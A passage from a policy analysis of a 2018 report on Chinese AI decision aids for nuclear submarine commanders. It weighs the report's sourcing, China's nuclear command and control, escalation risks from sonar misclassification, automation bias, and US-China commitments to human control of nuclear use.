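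Horowitz's *China's Undersea Strategy* (2026), written for the same commission, discusses AI at length, but in connection with uncrewed vehicles and a planned network of ocean sensors. PLA writers use the name "Deep Blue Brain" for the part of the network that would combine the data. Chen had suggested that a submarine's AI might draw on the navy's growing observation networks, and Horowitz and Brookes both confirm that China is building them. Horowitz adds that the system is still in development and that communication under water is difficult, so a submerged submarine might receive little of the data.

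### Two later stories by Chen

Chen's other reporting provides a rough test of how far to trust the February story. The July 2018 article and a September 2025 article about AI for hunting submarines both carry Chen's byline.

| | February 2018 | July 2018 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI advice for nuclear submarine commanders | Large uncrewed submarines | AI for hunting submarines |
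| Main source | Anonymous scientist | Researchers on the project, including its named leader | Study in a named journal |
| Main claim | A project is under way | Deployment in the early 2020s | A submarine's chance of escape could fall to 5% |
| What outsiders can check | Almost nothing | Whether the vehicles appear | The study's methods and results |

Lin Yang, who spoke to the newspaper for the July story, ran the 912 Project, a classified programme to develop new military underwater robots by 2021, according to Defense One's *China's Robot Subs Will Lean Heavily on AI*. Kania again suspected a deliberate signal, and had better evidence this time because the leader of a secret programme was discussing it under his own name.

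Two days after the story appeared, the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper in Beijing, played it down. According to Asia Times, it quoted an unnamed naval expert who said such a submarine was still far from deployment. The paper also accused foreign media of trying to create confrontation. This response would be odd if Beijing had planned the July disclosure as a deterrent. Different offices may have wanted different things, which is also a reason to be careful about what "Beijing" intended in February.

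Later evidence supports most of the July story. China unveiled a five-metre underwater vehicle in 2019 and paraded much larger ones in September 2025. By that autumn it was also testing two designs about 40 metres long in the South China Sea, according to Horowitz. The story's schedule looks optimistic, since Horowitz still describes China as moving towards fielding its range of vehicles. Chen evidently had access to people doing real work, which makes the February story more credible. But no comparable evidence about the commanders' software has emerged in more than eight years.

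The September 2025 story, Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*, is easier to assess. It reported a study in the journal *Electronics Optics & Control* led by Meng Hao, a senior engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute. Meng's system combines data from sonar buoys, underwater sensors and radar with the sea's temperature and salt levels to build a live picture of what is happening underwater. It also turns the results into simple instructions for military personnel, according to the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025). It is therefore a decision aid, but for people trying to find submarines.

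The 5% comes from computer simulations in which the system located its target about 95% of the time. Programmers decide how quiet a simulated submarine is and how well it evades detection, so the figure may not be a good guide to a real hunt. Neither the headline nor the subheading of Chen's story mentions simulations. The subheading also reverses the result by describing technology that could prevent "one in 20" submarines from escaping, when the claim was that only one in 20 would escape.

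Paul Schmitt, an expert on naval warfare affiliated with the US Naval War College, told DW that AI could help submarine hunters by evaluating data from many sensors and supporting human decisions. He thought this would remain difficult in practice because the underwater environment is so complex, and that a fully networked, AI-controlled system currently seemed optimistic. He also expected submarine designers to keep responding to new detection methods. DW suggested that psychological warfare might be the right context for the study. Kania had said something similar about the February 2018 story.

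The September story also changed in the retelling. A day or so later, Aliyeva (2025) reported in *China doubts artificial intelligence use in submarines*, on an Azerbaijani news site, that AI might reduce a crew's chances of survival "by up to 5%", which turns a near-certain loss into a small extra risk. Readers can check that version against Meng's paper, but for the February 2018 story they have only Chen's account of what the scientist said.

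## What the report means for nuclear command and control

Chen did not specify which kind of submarine the software was for. Kania asked in Defense One whether it would go only on attack submarines (SSNs) or also on ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs), such as the Type 096, then in development. She thought it was too soon to be alarmed about "killer AI with nukes", but she wanted to know when the PLA might let AI directly support its nuclear arsenal. The risks of a program that sorts sonar contacts depend on what the submarine carries and what else the program is connected to.

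### China's chain of nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders get warning of attack, decide on nuclear use, and send and carry out orders. Johnson explains in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* that NC3 must meet two conflicting demands. The weapons must always work when lawfully ordered, and they must never go off by accident or without authority. For example, requiring the crew to receive a code before firing helps to stop a rogue launch, but it also stops a lawful one if the radio fails.

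China publishes principles about its nuclear forces but few operational details. Most of what outsiders know comes from secondary sources, according to Saalman's (2026) survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*.

| Function | What it involves | Public information about China |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites and radars detect an attack | A long-standing weakness that China is working to fix |
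| Decision | Leaders judge the warning and choose a response | Probably only Xi Jinping can authorise a nuclear strike |
| Transmission | A genuine order reaches the forces | Submarines receive very low frequency radio |
| Execution | Crews check the order and fire | Very little about procedures on submarines |
| Safeguards | Rules and devices prevent unauthorised use | Mainly procedures; no definitive evidence of electronic locks |

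China's nuclear command and control is highly centralised. Kania (2019) writes in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* that nuclear authority rests with the Central Military Commission, through which Xi commands the armed forces, and that the commission is fairly unlikely to delegate a launch decision. Wood, Stone and Corbett, in a 2024 report that Saalman cites, expected nuclear orders to go directly from the commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. When Kania wrote, the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, still kept its warheads in central storage, away from the missiles.

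This arrangement doesn't work well for submarines, because a missile submarine can't deter an attack if its warheads are ashore. The navy therefore has to load them before a nuclear patrol. After that, the main barrier to an unauthorised launch is the crew following procedure, unless the missiles have permissive action links, which block a weapon until someone enters the right code. Kania found no definitive evidence that China uses these links, though it could probably build them.

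Communication is also difficult. Very low frequency radio reaches only a few tens of metres into seawater, and a submarine that transmits a reply may give away its position. Kania, citing another of Chen's stories, wrote that in late 2018 China was finishing a transmitter for extremely low frequencies, which reach deeper. She thought it was unclear what a captain would have authority to do when out of contact.

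### A sonar and tactics aid on an attack submarine

An aid of this kind on an attack submarine is outside NC3 because it does not warn leaders of a nuclear attack or handle their orders, and the boat carries no ballistic missiles. If the anonymous scientist was describing such an aid, the word "nuclear" in Chen's headline refers only to how the submarine is powered.

The aid could still affect nuclear risk by helping the boat hunt an opponent's missile submarines. These submarines give a country a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack has destroyed much of its other forces. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that such forces survive largely because they are hard to find and to track long enough to attack. Machine learning could in principle make finding and tracking them easier. Horowitz and his coauthors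 also expect governments that fear losing their second-strike capability to accept riskier forms of automation, so better sonar in one navy could lead another country to trust its own machines more than it should.

Sonar would have to improve greatly to threaten a large fleet of missile submarines. Suppose a country has eight at sea and its opponent has a 90% chance of tracking each one, independently of the others. The chance of tracking all eight at once is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%. If the chance for each boat is 50%, the chance of tracking all eight falls to one in 256. If the country had only two boats at sea, the chance of tracking both would be one in four, so India, which has a small missile submarine fleet, has more reason to worry than the United States.

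The assumption of independence understates the risk to the country hiding its submarines, because a breakthrough that works against one boat would probably work against its sister ships too. A government might also react to a breakthrough that it merely suspects. Horowitz and colleagues make this point about automation in general, arguing that what an opponent believes a system can do matters as well as what it can do.

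Misidentification is a more immediate danger. In a conventional war, a Chinese captain might sink a missile submarine that the software has labelled an attack submarine. The opponent could reasonably take this as the start of a campaign against its nuclear forces. Horowitz and colleagues use the term "inadvertent escalation" for a deliberate act that crosses an opponent's red line without the attacker knowing it. A human sonar operator could make the same mistake, and good software might prevent it, but navies have few recordings of foreign missile submarines to train it on.

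### The same aid on a missile submarine

On a missile submarine, the aid is peripheral to NC3. It advises the crew who would carry out an order, but has no part in warning the leaders or transmitting their decision. Its advice could determine whether the crew is alive and in radio contact when the order comes.

Software that gives submarine commanders good advice would make nuclear war less likely. A submarine that can evade its hunters is a more reliable second-strike force, and leaders who trust that force can wait when a warning is ambiguous. Retellings of Chen's story give this benefit little attention, but it is probably the main reason a navy would want such software on a missile submarine.

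Bad advice could make a captain believe that the boat and its missiles are about to be lost. Under the arrangements Kania describes, the captain would have no authority to fire the missiles. It is unknown whether the crew could physically fire them, because that depends on the electronic locks.

A partial precedent occurred in October 1962, when US warships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface near Cuba. The boat carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. By one officer's account, which others dispute, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo before his colleagues calmed him down.

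A false alarm on a Chinese submarine would more likely lead to a response short of a launch. The captain might dive to escape and go too deep to receive radio messages, leaving Beijing unable to reach part of its nuclear force. Or the captain might break radio silence to report an attack, which would carry the software's mistake into NC3. The leadership would then have a report that an enemy was attacking its nuclear forces, with little means of checking it, and might not know that the report began with a classifier.

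How sure the captain needs to be depends on the action. If *L* is the harm from ignoring a real threat and *C* is the harm from reacting to a false one, reacting makes sense when the probability that the threat is real exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). For example, if ignoring a real pursuer is 50 times as bad as making an unnecessary evasive turn, the captain should turn away whenever the probability is above one in 51, or about 2%. If sinking an innocent vessel is twice as bad as losing the submarine, the captain should be at least two-thirds sure before firing a torpedo.

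An alarm with a 9% chance of being real, like those in the earlier sonar classifier example, therefore justifies a quiet turn but not firing a torpedo. If the screen shows only the word "threat", the commander can't tell whether an alarm is reliable enough to justify firing.

In 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and the screen in front of the officer Stanislav Petrov flashed "launch" and "missile strike". Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction. Horowitz and colleagues note that the system had measured flashes of light, and that a display showing this would have been less likely to encourage automation bias. However, the operator would then need time to interpret the data. A sonar aid could likewise show a new sound and its direction, with a probability attached, instead of reporting a torpedo.

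### Software that handles launch orders

Software that receives, authenticates or acts on launch orders is part of NC3 under any definition. Zhu Min's "runaway submarine" would need software like this that also controlled the steering and could fire without an order or a willing crew. Chen described no such connection between the decision aid and the missiles. The anonymous scientist's remark about a "human hand on every critical post" suggests there was none, though the scientist did not say whether missile launch was one of those posts.

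Some ways of automating launch orders are more dangerous than others. A program that only decodes and displays a message cannot start a war by itself, but it could still reject a genuine order or present a false one as genuine.

Governments have automated parts of this process for decades. In 1968 the US Strategic Air Command began using a computerised system to transmit emergency orders to its forces. The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, often called the "dead hand". Former Soviet officers disagree about how automatic it was and whether it ever entered service, but Horowitz and colleagues piece together roughly this sequence:

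1. Soviet leaders would switch the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors would look for light, radiation, shaking and pressure from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they found any, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the military's General Staff.
4. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, somewhere between about 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority would pass to duty officers in a bunker.
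5. The officers would launch rockets that broadcast firing codes to the missile silos as they flew over.

In these accounts, people still made the final decision. The system was meant to relieve Soviet leaders of pressure to fire early on an ambiguous warning, since retaliation would follow even if they were dead. A Chinese government worried about an American first strike might find such a system attractive.

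Johnson suggests that authoritarian governments in general may favour automation because it lets a small trusted circle keep control of nuclear weapons. This is plausible at headquarters, where software could reduce the number of officers who handle an order. It is much less plausible on a submarine, because software that could launch missiles at sea would take control away from Beijing. A leadership reluctant to trust its captains with that power has little reason to give it to software.

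### How the story entered the debate

Little connects Chen's story to research on AI and nuclear weapons. The clearest link is Kania's 2019 paper on Chinese NC3, in which she wrote that, "according to credible reporting", the navy's nuclear submarines would get an AI decision-support system to reduce the burden on commanding officers. Her footnote cites Chen's story and her own commentary in Defense One.

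In that commentary she had warned that nobody could verify the story. The footnote adds no evidence about the project, and the next one cites only a review of Chinese research on recognising underwater targets. The story was therefore being called "credible" 18 months later, although its only source was still the anonymous scientist.

Kania relied little on Chen's story. She wrote that Chinese advances in decision support "might be applied" to NC3, but concluded that there was not yet unambiguous evidence of AI in the PLA's existing system. Johnson reached the same conclusion from open sources and cited neither the story nor Kania's commentary on it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent investigations would provide, because they drew on much of the same public material.

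Other researchers did not rely on the story. Horowitz and colleagues base their discussion of Chinese decision-support systems mainly on Saalman's work and a November 2017 report by Kania, which predates Chen's story. Saalman's 2026 survey cites three of Chen's other articles in its sections on China, including the July 2018 one about robotic submarines, but not the February story.

The survey also offers no evidence of AI on Chinese missile submarines. Saalman writes that China's submarine-launched missiles, the JL-2 and JL-3, do not feature in the country's discussions of AI, and her examples of Chinese AI at sea are mostly uncrewed vessels. She thinks that two types of bomber, the H-6N and H-20, may have automated decision aids. Her list includes many systems where AI might be useful but its use is unconfirmed, so the absence of missile submarines counts slightly against reading Chen's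 story as being about them.

### Support tools and human judgement

The story bears on a dispute about whether nuclear-armed states can use AI safely as long as people make the decisions. Horowitz and colleagues argue that decision-support systems are not inherently destabilising, since they could help leaders see that no attack is coming or give them more time to think. The danger is over-reliance, especially if leaders expect software to make up for missing information.

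Their best example is VRYAN, a Soviet computer program from the Cold War. It compared American and Soviet strength and was supposed to calculate when the Kremlin would have to strike first to stop the United States gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to give it reports that matched what their leaders already feared, and the figures it produced seemed to confirm those fears. Many of the leaders had trained as engineers and may have found numbers especially convincing. VRYAN could not launch anything, but it contributed to the Soviet war scare of 1983.

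A navy can test a sonar aid on recordings of real ships and measure how often it is wrong, so a captain can base trust in it on a known error rate, at least in familiar waters. Nobody can test a program like VRYAN this way, because it predicts a surprise nuclear attack and there are no past cases to test it on. A leader would have to trust such a program largely without evidence of its accuracy.

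Johnson is more pessimistic. He argues that officers may come to treat the software as knowing better than they do, and that people tend to make less effort when they share a task with a machine, as they do when they share one with other people. Support tools could then replace judgement without anyone deciding that they should. He also argues that tactical and strategic uses of AI cannot be neatly separated. The missile submarine that dives out of radio range on bad advice is an example, since a decision about evading one contact becomes a problem for the national leadership.

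Johnson writes in his abstract that decision-support tools become "fundamentally destabilizing", but in the body of the article he calls them "not necessarily destabilizing". The milder claim fits his evidence better, because he mentions research in which people trained about automation bias made fewer errors of certain kinds. A navy can therefore reduce the problem with such training.

It also matters which errors a navy tries hardest to avoid. In a 2018 article cited by Kania and by Horowitz and colleagues, Saalman found that Chinese experts worried more about missing a real attack than about false alarms. American officials tend to worry more about false alarms. China's early warning has been weak and its arsenal comparatively small, so an undetected first strike might leave it little to retaliate with.

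If designers applied the same priority to submarines, they would set the software to raise an alarm on weak evidence, and crews would get more false alarms. But Saalman was writing about warning of an attack on China's nuclear forces, and her finding may not apply to sonar. A missile submarine that reacts to every faint noise becomes easier to find, so its designers also have a strong reason to limit false alarms.

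### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries had held their first intergovernmental talks on AI that May but produced no joint statement. Saalman regards the November agreement as an advance because China's earlier declarations had called for human control of "relevant weapon systems" without mentioning nuclear ones.

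China returned to the broader wording in its November 2025 arms control white paper, which calls for ensuring that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control". Saalman takes this as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change. However, a general white paper does not cancel a specific joint statement, and the broader phrase could cover more weapons, such as torpedoes, although the white paper leaves "relevant" open to interpretation. China also declined to endorse the *Blueprint for Action*, a 2024 multilateral document that includes human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

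Neither commitment would restrict the system Chen described. The 2024 statement concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, which in China is almost certainly Xi's to make, not a submarine captain's. An aid that helps an attack submarine follow an American missile submarine has nothing to do with that decision. On a Chinese missile submarine, the software could mistake a fishing boat for an enemy vessel hunting the submarine, the captain could report an attack, and Xi could order a nuclear strike partly because of the report. China would still have kept its commitment, because a human would have made the decision.

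The white paper's wording wouldn't rule out such a system either. A decision aid is arguably not a weapon system, and the one in Chen's story is already under human control in the ordinary sense, because the captain can ignore it.

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review comes closer. It committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment to the evidence that reaches the president, which could include a submarine's report of an attack. The Trump administration did not publish its own review in 2025, and Saalman writes that it has not explicitly overturned this policy. But even this policy requires only that a person be involved, so a captain who passes on the software's mistake would satisfy it.

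A promise covering Chen's system would have to address how crews use such software. It might require a person to check the raw sonar data before reporting an attack, or require the report to state which parts came from a machine. Other countries could hardly verify either rule without access to the submarine. Johnson thinks governments probably could not verify a ban on using AI to authorise nuclear launches either, but that they should still explore one.
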